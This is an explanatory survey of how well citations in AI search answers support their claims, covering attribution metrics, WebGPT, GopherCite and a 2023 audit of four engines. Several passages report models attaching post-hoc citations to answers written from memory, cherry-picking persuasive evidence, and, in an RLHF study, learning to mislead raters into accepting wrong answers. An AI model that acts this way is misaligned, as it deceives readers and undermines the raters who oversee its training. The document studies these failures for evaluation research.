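# Raters and readers who trust cited answers without checking the sources

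## What a citation promises and how support is measured

Generative search engines retrieve web pages, use them to write an answer to a query, and cite them. Examples include Perplexity, the search modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Deep research agents run many searches on their own and write a long report with citations. A citation is usually a small number or link after a sentence, and it lets readers check the sentence against the page. Since the early 2020s, researchers have measured how often cited pages support the sentences and how often readers check.

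Google's AI Overview, asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, answered 1987 and linked to three web pages. The New York Times checked the links in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). One link led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. The third led to the museum's Wikipedia page, which gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who saw only the later year there could have counted 1987 as confirmed. A reader who noticed the contradiction would have had to look for a better source that the answer did not link. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day.

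### Four questions behind one marker

A citation marker makes it easy to confuse four questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the system relied on the source when it wrote the sentence. In the Marley case, all three pages existed and one partly supported the date, but the date was wrong. What the system relied on is unknown. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, an account of the audit that the Times commissioned from the startup Oumi, Webb (2026) concedes that outsiders cannot know exactly what text Google gives its model.

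Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of these to check, because a program can do it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. When an address failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They took an archived copy to mean that a real page had gone offline, and the lack of one to mean that the model had probably invented the address. Depending on the model, 5–18% of addresses did not load and 3–13% had apparently never existed, though some of those may be real pages that the archive never captured. These were mostly models from 2025, and the problem is easy to fix. When the researchers gave three somewhat newer models a link-checking tool, the share of broken addresses in their final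 answers fell below 1%.

Invented sources still get past people with good reason to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. Researchers presumably included these references without opening the sources.

Whether the model relied on the cited document is much harder to establish, and a reader can almost never see it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way.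 They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

To test for the causal part, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for cited answers, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer into a passage unrelated to that claim and ran the question again. If the citation moved to the doctored passage, the model was matching words. It moved in 12% of cases when the doctored passage was random and in 57% when it was relevant but had previously been ignored by the model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and included a control run without the phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger; after they added four words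 to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead. Their rates were lower, at 14.0% on the question set from the earlier study and 2.9% on a set built from general web pages. The rates differ partly because the models were different and partly because the earlier study counted only reruns in which the original phrase came back. The 57% is best read as a high-end figure for one model.

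*Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the relevant value in every retrieved passage, so a model that still gave the old value must have been answering from memory. Four small open models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of such answers, about as often as when they used the passages. This suggests that readers can infer almost nothing about where a sentence came from just because it has a citation.

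Whether a model relied on the page it cites matters more to readers who won't open that page. A system that writes from memory and adds citations afterwards will make errors wherever its memory is out of date, and the citation markers on those errors will look the same as the markers on correct claims. For readers prepared to open the page, it is enough that the page supports the claim, however the model arrived at it.

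### The "according to" test

People most often confuse support with truth. The standard definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, a group based mostly at Google. They call a statement *s*, understood as of a particular time, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, where *P* is the set of source passages the system supplied. The generic hearer is an idealization, so in practice a pool of raters stands in for it.

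A rater has to settle what the sentence means before applying the test. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. If the source paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the claim passes even though the paragraph doesn't state his age, because the rater can work it out from the dates. The test allows this kind of inference, but raters can differ over how much to accept. Another of the paper's examples gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes, the sum of three films' running times (178, 179 and 201 minutes). To accept that figure, the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim doesn't refer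 to the extended editions.

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, and had five of them judge each item. The annotators first saw the output without its source and decided whether they could interpret it. Hiding the source was crucial because people who can see it tend to read a vague sentence charitably. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. A sentence failed if it was only partly supported, left out important context, or changed a slight detail. Annotators could flag and drop an item if understanding its source took expert knowledge. This is sensible for testing a definition, but it removes some of the cases where a reader most needs help.

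The "according to" test deliberately leaves out truth, and Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures, so a supported claim can be false. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that he claimed to have won. A day later, according to the Miami Herald article, Google was naming him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists. A citation to his post would have passed the test.

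An outdated source can mislead readers just as an invented one can. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked a search assistant in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The assistant ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The article was real and had presumably once been accurate. This case shows why the formal definition includes a time. A strict rater would object that an old article cannot establish who runs a company today, but a hurried rater would find the name on the page and accept the citation.

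A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which tests research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, quotes an answer that put the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine at about 91% and cited a paper by its number in the PubMed database. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the PubMed number led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations in that audit led nowhere. Of those that led to a paper, 15.9% did not support the claim, according to a model judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater); with a judge from a different model family, the share was 10.6%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern in reports by 14 models, which reliably linked to working, relevant pages but did worst on factual accuracy.

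In Webb's sample of 1,609 AI Overviews, 52% gave the correct answer but contained at least one claim that the cited text did not support. Correctness covered only the question asked, while support covered every claim in the overview, including side remarks.

### Recall, precision and their harmonic mean

Judgments of individual sentences are usually combined into two scores for the whole answer, citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced both measures for an audit of commercial search engines. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

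For recall, Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and count every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

Precision needs a rule for citations that support only part of a sentence. Take the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", with one source for the heart and another for cholesterol. Neither page is enough alone, but together they cover everything, and it would be odd to punish a system for combining them. A partly supporting citation therefore counts if the citations together fully support the sentence and no single one does so by itself. With $T_{\text{full}}$ for the fully supporting citations, $T_{\text{part}}$ for the partly supporting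 ones that meet this condition, and $N$ for all citations in the answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. An invented four-sentence answer shows the arithmetic.

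| Sentence | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, which supports all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Two, each supporting half, together all of it | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | One, which does not support it | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | none to count |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6.

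Deleting the bad citation from sentence 3 of the example raises precision to 3/3 but leaves recall at 2/4, because an uncited sentence lowers only recall. If one of the two sources for sentence 2 supported the whole sentence, the other would no longer count as a correct citation, even though it still supports half the sentence. Precision would then fall to 2/4, although the reader would have lost nothing. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and almost no precision.

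Neither measure accounts for which statement the reader cares about. Wallat and colleagues show an example in which a user asks how long a character named Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citation markers on the word "novel" and the book's title, but none on "three months", the only information the user asked for.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, also has assessors judge support sentence by sentence, but it gives partial credit for partial support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes three grades of support and weighted versions of precision and recall. For audits done by software, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that checking a claim against only the opening of the cited passage inflates the rate of unsupported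 citations severalfold. In the same study, a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of the harder ones that people had labeled. Percentages from two audits can be compared only if the audits used comparable counting rules and checkers.

### Raters, preference data and reward models

Raters are people who score or compare AI answers for an evaluation or for training, whereas a reader uses an answer for their own ends. What raters catch depends on what a developer asks of them. One task is to apply the "according to" test with the source open. Another is to judge how helpful and informative an answer is, which Liu and colleagues call perceived utility, and a rater can do that without opening anything. Developers also collect preference data, records of which of two answers a rater preferred, and use them to rank models and to train them. For training they usually fit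 a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score $r$ such that the gap between two scores predicts the vote:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the answering model to produce higher-scoring answers.

Suppose answers A and B make the same two well-sourced claims, but B adds a confident third whose citation leads to an irrelevant page. A rater who opens the page marks B down, but one who doesn't picks B because it looks fuller and better documented. After enough votes for B, the reward model scores similar answers more highly, and training produces more of them. The fault spreads when whatever produces it also makes the answer more appealing. If the bad citation made no difference to how B looked, the votes would split evenly,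 and training would neither remove the fault nor spread it. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect, in which training on human feedback penalizes "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed replies.

Some direct evidence supports the neutral case. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents with the model that all three started from. The agents' training had rewarded correct final answers, which were checked automatically, and had ignored citations. Two agents moved their citations to doctored passages about as often as the original model did, and the third did so slightly more often. The study could detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

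## WebGPT and GopherCite, the first assistants trained on ratings of cited answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested search agents whose training did not take citations into account. Two earlier research systems, WebGPT (presented by OpenAI in December 2021) and GopherCite (presented by DeepMind in March 2022), learned from raters who could see the evidence. Both teams wanted non-experts to rate factual accuracy. Researching a claim from scratch is slow, and two raters may use different methods and disagree. Checking a claim against a quoted passage is faster and follows a clearer procedure, so both teams had their models supply the passages.

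### How WebGPT gathered its quotes

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. Nearly all the questions it answered came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, its past actions and the part of the page it had reached. It replied with one command, such as to search Bing, click a link, scroll or quote. The quote command saved an extract from the page with its title and domain name.

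Browsing continued until the model ended it or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotes. The model then received the question and the saved quotes, but not the pages they came from, and wrote an answer with numbered references. In one randomly chosen example, about why some words count as bad, it saved five quotes, three of them from the same Vermont Public Radio page. Its answer cited two of the five quotes, both from that page.

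The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. OpenAI then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a rater judged two answers to the same question, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of them. The best version of WebGPT researched and answered each question 64 times and kept the answer with the highest reward score. Each attempt had its own quotes, so this step selected the evidence as well as the wording. Reinforcement learning, which uses the score to adjust the model, added little further improvement.

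### What WebGPT's raters had to check

A full comparison took about ten minutes. The rater read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy those references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. The rater then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on several points, and gave a final rating for overall usefulness. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters were meant to give unsupported information the most weight in the final rating.

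Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to look beyond the collected quotes, because independent research would have been "difficult and subjective". For most of the project, the claim-by-claim check was compulsory in only a tenth of the comparisons, and in the rest a rater could skip to the final rating. Only the final rating trained the reward model, which received the question, the quotes and the answer but never the pages. Anything a rater noticed about how well the quotes supported the answer could therefore affect training only through the rating of overall usefulness. *WebGLM* (2023) describes a later assistant of the same kind, whose evaluators scored references and answers separately.

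*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 written explanations that WebGPT raters gave for their choices with 50 by specialists in fields such as biology, law and economics. The WebGPT raters generally judged accuracy by looking for a statement in the supplied documents, which covered only part of the answer. Specialists mentioned accuracy 36 times and the raters 20 times. Specialists also treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for the raters. The two groups judged different questions, and the specialists wrote about three times as much, which probably inflates the gap. Still, raters who check answers this way would be expected to pay less attention to completeness, because an omission leaves no unsupported sentence to mark. One specialist noticed that two answers about baldness both left out genetics.

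### What the preference votes showed

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, in a comparison where both had references. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but OpenAI removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers for that comparison because Reddit answers rarely have any. It also hired new raters for the Reddit comparison, gave them much shorter instructions, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. The raters who saw references were not told to look things up.

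The 69% shows that raters could prefer WebGPT's answers even without citations, but it doesn't measure how much citations add, because the comparison answers changed too. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, partly because Reddit answers differ in style and are often low-effort. They also suspected that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because raters, whom the method relies on to catch errors, had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

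### Two warnings from WebGPT's developers

Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even when those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting a question's assumptions. To test the habit, they asked about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in skeptical, neutral and affirming versions, such as "Who composed Twinkle Twinkle Little Star?" and "How old was Mozart when he composed Twinkle Twinkle Little Star?". The affirming versions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though 60 questions were too few to settle it. The test also could not show that the ratings had caused the habit, because a model that searches for the words in a loaded question will tend to find pages that share its assumption, however the model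 was trained.

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) reports that WebGPT's documents were sufficient to answer 85% of 20 sampled ELI5 questions, compared with about half for the human demonstrators' documents and for plain Bing results. This outside check suggests that WebGPT usually collected enough evidence to answer the question, but a set of quotes can be sufficient and still be one-sided.

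The WebGPT paper also warned about unearned authority. The model made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and people already tend to over-trust automated advice (automation bias). Fewer errors may therefore not be enough to prevent readers from being misled more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cited system makes 10 false claims in every hundred and an uncited one makes 20, but readers accept 90% of the cited system's false claims and 40% of the uncited system's. Readers would then believe nine false claims per hundred from the cited system and eight from the uncited one.

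### GopherCite puts a quote beside the answer

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time. They objected to bare links because readers have to find the relevant passage themselves. GopherCite instead showed a short answer with a single verbatim quote beside it, so that a rater could judge in a few moments whether the quote supported the answer. Later interfaces that show quotes or previews are based on the same reasoning.

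GopherCite sent the user's question to Google, read long stretches of the top results, and wrote an answer followed by a quote. While it was quoting, software limited its output to text that occurred in the source. With $c$ for the retrieved documents, the order of writing is:

$$P(\text{answer, quote} \mid \text{question}, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, c) \cdot P(\text{quote} \mid \text{answer, question}, c)$$

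GopherCite generated its answer before it selected a quote. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quote reflected how the model had reached the answer. Requiring quotes to be verbatim prevented the model from inventing them, but did nothing to make the choice of quote fair.

Raters compared two answers, each with its quote and page title, and marked whether each was plausible and whether it was supported. "Plausible" meant a reasonable, on-topic reply. "Supported" meant that the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. This is stricter than the "according to" test, since a rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported. An answer could be supported without being plausible, or the reverse. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that has its seeds on the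 outside, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters marked this supported but not plausible.

GopherCite's rules about outside information were stricter than OpenAI's. Raters couldn't see the page's web address and were instructed to use only the app. They were also instructed to treat every quote as coming from Wikipedia and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, although GopherCite quoted other sites too. One tie-breaker favored answers that "make you read less", for example through shorter evidence. Shorter quotes save raters time but leave less room for qualifications.

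Raters judged 80% of the best GopherCite system's answers both supported and plausible on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 67% on 121 ELI5 questions. Human-written reference answers to the factual questions, paired with Wikipedia paragraphs, reached 83.5%. GopherCite could decline to answer when its best candidate scored below a threshold on the reward model. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the rates rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. The ELI5 questions were probably easier than average, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer included a link.

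DeepMind also ran preference tests against human answers and left the citations in. A tie counts as half a vote in all four tests in the table.

| Comparison | Citations shown? | Outside checking | Share preferring the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT and human demonstrators | Yes, on both sides | Not required | 56% |
| WebGPT and top Reddit answers | No | Search engine, for claims that weren't obvious | 69% |
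| GopherCite and Natural Questions reference answers | Yes, on both sides | Not allowed | 49.5% |
| GopherCite and top Reddit answers with links | Yes, on both sides | Not allowed | 42.9% |

The percentages don't rank the two systems, since the questions, raters and opponents all differed.

### Supported but untrue

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotes judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, while raters who saw the same answers without quotes, next to a list of trusted correct answers, judged 22.4% truthful.

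When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan from a page about the drink. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true, so the task was more to blame than their credulity. Few web pages explain that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite had nothing to quote for the true answer. When it was asked how much of the brain people use, it found an article debunking the ten-percent myth and answered correctly.

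WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time on the same question set. OpenAI's raters had judged whether sources were trustworthy, while DeepMind told its raters to assume they were, which may explain some of the gap. The systems also differed in their base models, search methods and the way people scored them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the system under test picks the evidence

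Both projects assumed that raters would judge reliably if they had the evidence in front of them. GopherCite's baselines support this for irrelevant evidence. When Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5% of the pairs. With the article's opening sentence, they accepted 19.1%. Raters were clearly reading the quotes and did not accept useless ones just because the answer was true.

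Relevant but selective evidence is much harder to catch. In a random sample of GopherCite's answers, one question asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from. GopherCite answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska" and quoted a page promoting Alaskan salmon that described "our sockeye salmon". Raters marked the answer supported and plausible. Sockeye also comes from Canada and Russia, but raters couldn't have learned that from the quote. Menick and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which a system cites one study and the reader doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

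In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had judges answer questions about a long text they hadn't read. Excerpts picked by people made the judges more accurate, but written arguments for each possible answer did not. This supports the decision to show quotes.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested an adviser with a side to defend. A language model argued for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, and could use quotes that software had matched to the text. Human judges reached 78% accuracy, up from 60% with no adviser, so verified quotes helped even when the adviser was arguing for an assigned side. But the judges did badly when the adviser was defending the wrong answer, most often because they failed to get it to reveal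 the key quotes. When language models acted as judges, accuracy fell as the researchers made the adviser more persuasive. One of their methods was to generate up to 16 arguments and keep the one that a scoring model rated most convincing. This closely resembles WebGPT's choice among 64 answers, with the important difference that WebGPT was not told to defend a wrong answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on reward scores derived from human judgments and let it choose its own answers to questions about long passages. Its accuracy barely changed, but raters became much more likely to accept its mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The raters had the passage in front of them and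 used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. GopherCite's verbatim rule would have blocked the persuasive answers that relied on invented evidence, but not those that relied on real fragments taken selectively from the passage. Three minutes is too short to read several thousand words, so the experiment is weak evidence about patient raters. It is closer to the ordinary situation of someone who could check the whole source but has time only for the part shown.

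Both teams proposed debate as the remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the first one's claim. Early trials were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and found that judges did about as well without any arguments. Khan and colleagues had better results with stronger models and verified quotes. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with two opposing debaters, ten points higher than with a single adviser. Each debater could search the complete story for a damaging quote, whereas an opponent challenging a cited answer drawn from the open web would first have to find the page that the answer left out.

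## The 2023 Stanford audit of four generative search engines

WebGPT and GopherCite showed raters short quotes, but the commercial products that followed mostly linked to whole web pages. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues at Stanford collected answers from four of these products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and paid people to open the links. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet give in-line citations.

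One answer about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries credited the telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and cited a NASA page. The page reported only that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet for the first time. A reader who asks because they know little about the telescope would probably not notice the difference.

### Twelve kinds of question

Liu and colleagues put the same 1,450 queries to each system. Seven hundred came from Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries that DeepMind had also used. The researchers divided those 700 into seven types by whether Wikipedia answers the question in a paragraph, list, table or not at all, and whether a short phrase is enough to answer it.

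The other 750 came in five sets of 150. One set had essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?" Another had debate questions written by a language model, and a third had how-to searches such as "cut avocado". The last two came from the Reddit forum ELI5. One of these used old posts. For the other, the researchers sent each new question to the systems as soon as someone posted it, before search engines could index the thread. Scores on the live questions were only slightly lower, so the systems were not relying heavily on finding the original Reddit answers.

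The researchers kept each system's first complete reply. NeevaAI, which displayed its answers within an ordinary page of search results, gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries, so its scores cover only the queries it answered. The other three systems answered almost every query.

### Usefulness first, sources afterwards

The raters were 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To qualify, they read guidelines and rated five sample answers, and the researchers sent them individual feedback on their mistakes. Each answer in the main study had one rater, who evaluated it in three steps.

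The worker first saw the question and the answer without its citations, and rated on a five-point scale whether the answer was fluent and whether it was helpful and informative. The citations then appeared, and the worker unticked any sentences that needed no source. The worker opened the cited pages only in the last step, judged whether each one supported its sentence fully, partly or not at all, and copied out any supporting passage. The guidelines warned that well-written answers could contain slight errors that are easy to miss at first glance.

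Because workers scored utility before they saw the citations, the score records their first impression of the text alone. Citations could not make an answer look more reliable, and workers who later found an irrelevant source had already given their score. The audit therefore can't show whether citations increase trust, but it does show how useful an answer seems to someone who has checked nothing, much like a reader who ignores the citation markers.

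Workers took about four minutes on average to complete all three steps for an answer with citations. They earned $1.00 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each one without, which the researchers estimated came to $15 an hour. The systems produced roughly 5,500 answers, so pay for the main round of ratings was at most about $5,500. A reader who checked a dozen cited answers a day at the same pace would spend 48 minutes on it.

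To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had three workers rate each of 250 randomly chosen answers.

| Judgment | Pairs of raters who agreed |
|---|---|
| The answer is fluent | 88.5% |
| The answer is helpful and informative | 86.4% |
| The sentence needs a source | 94.6% |
| The citation supports the sentence | 82.0% |
| The citations together fully support the sentence | 82.2% |

The agreement on fluency and helpfulness is less impressive than it looks. The researchers merged the five-point scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" before comparing raters, and the average rating was about 4.5. If, say, 92% of ratings fell under "agree", two raters would match about 85% of the time by chance. The merging also hid any disagreement between a 4 and a 5, and all four systems had average helpfulness scores in that range. The agreement on whether sources supported the answers is stronger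 evidence, because those verdicts were more mixed and chance would have produced fewer matches. Even so, trained raters with the page open disagreed in nearly one pair out of five.

### Results by system

| System | Fluency (of 5) | Perceived utility (of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
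| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Raters liked the answers from all four systems, but on average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences (recall), and only about three quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

The 51.5% figure became the best-known result, and some accounts distorted it. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), stated in a subheading that "50% of generative search engine responses lack supportive citations". The figure is a share of sentences, and a response usually contains several. A sentence also failed if its citation supported most of it but missed one detail, so the figure does not mean that half of the sentences had no supporting source at all.

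The average also gives all four systems equal weight, so it is pulled down by YouChat, whose recall was 11.1%, mainly because its answers often had no citations. The other three systems cited regularly and average 65.0%, which means about a third of their sentences lacked full support, compared with about half across all four. Precision depends much less on YouChat and averages 78.1% without it.

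Precision is the more worrying measure for readers who trust citation markers, because a sentence with no marker at least doesn't appear to have a source. Roughly one in ten of Bing Chat's citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to, compared with more than one in four for NeevaAI and perplexity.ai.

Recall and precision also varied with the kind of question. On the All Souls essay questions, average recall was 44.3% and average precision was 67.8%. On Google queries with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, they were 65.9% and 81.5%. Liu and colleagues suspected that recall falls when the search finds no page that answers the question, because the system then writes sentences that no page supports. For example, a search for one of the Google queries, "how many grammys does beyonce have without destiny's child", may find her total number of awards or an article about the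 group's first Grammy. The answers to such questions were often awkward collections of loosely related facts.

### A correlation based on four points

Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility, and concluded that the answers that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. The figure can be recomputed from the table above. With $p_i$ for a system's precision, $u_i$ for its utility, and a bar for the average over the four systems:

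$$r = \frac{\sum (p_i - \bar{p})(u_i - \bar{u})}{\sqrt{\sum (p_i - \bar{p})^2 \, \sum (u_i - \bar{u})^2}} = \frac{-3.766}{\sqrt{353.29 \times 0.0440}} \approx -0.955$$

The calculation is correct, but it reduces about 5,500 answers to four data points. Under the usual statistical assumptions, four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4.5% of the time. The correlation was also the strongest of the four between the two quality scores and the two citation scores.

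A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Utility ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62, while precision ranged over 26 percentage points. An increase of 10 percentage points in precision went with a drop of about 0.1 in utility, a difference few users would notice.

The pattern also depends heavily on the two extreme systems. Perplexity.ai scored slightly higher than NeevaAI on both precision and utility, so the two middle systems run against the trend. The correlation between recall and utility is even less stable, changing from −0.53 for all four systems to +0.96 without YouChat.

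The relationship changes sign across kinds of question. Liu and colleagues published average scores for each of the twelve kinds, and the correlation between precision and utility across these averages is about +0.74. It is also positive within each system, ranging from about +0.25 for Bing Chat to +0.77 for perplexity.ai. This is probably because a question with a clear answer on the web is easier to answer well and with correct citations.

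So the −0.96 correlation is not evidence that the more helpful-looking answers from any one product had worse citations. Liu went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, advising readers to be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing. That may be good advice, but raters scored whole answers and never judged how convincing each statement was. The researchers released their ratings, so others could test answer by answer whether looking more helpful goes with having worse citations.

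Among the four systems, raters gave the lowest average utility score to the one with the most reliable citations and the highest to the one with the least reliable. Someone who chose between these products by reading their answers, without opening any links, would have had no reason to pick the one with the most reliable citations. A developer who trained a system on such scores would have had no reason to improve its citations.

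### Well-supported answers that miss the question

Liu and colleagues attributed the trade-off to how much a system copies from its sources. A page almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. A system that writes more freely can stay on topic, but it is more likely to say things its sources don't support.

The audit gives the example of the All Souls question "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" Ordinary search results for it are mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied a line about cooperation driving evolution from one page and a line naming mutation and competition as the driving forces from another, then asked the user for an opinion. The citations fully supported both sentences, but neither sentence was about society. YouChat cited nothing and gave a fairly bland reply, that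 cooperation and competition had both shaped society, but it did address the question.

The researchers measured copying with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words. They compared each supported or partly supported sentence with the passage the rater had taken from the source. Bing Chat scored 44.1, NeevaAI 30.0, YouChat 28.6 and perplexity.ai 22.3. The correlation between this score and precision was 0.80, which fits the explanation but again depends on one system, Bing Chat. Without it, the correlation is about −0.4, because perplexity.ai copied the least of the remaining three and had the highest precision. The measure also leaves out unsupported sentences, which made up most of YouChat's output.

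The scores by question type are better evidence for the copying explanation. If copying makes answers less useful mainly when no page addresses the question, the trade-off between citation precision and utility should be strong for essay questions and weak for simple factual ones. On the All Souls essay questions, the correlation between precision and utility across the four systems was −0.94, and Bing Chat's utility was 4.15 against YouChat's 4.53. On the Google queries that a Wikipedia paragraph answers with a short phrase, the correlation was zero. Bing Chat's citations were much more precise than NeevaAI's on these queries, and raters still found its answers more useful. One exception to the pattern is questions that require combining entries in a table, which are hard to answer by copying but show almost no trade-off.

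### Rewording the same evidence

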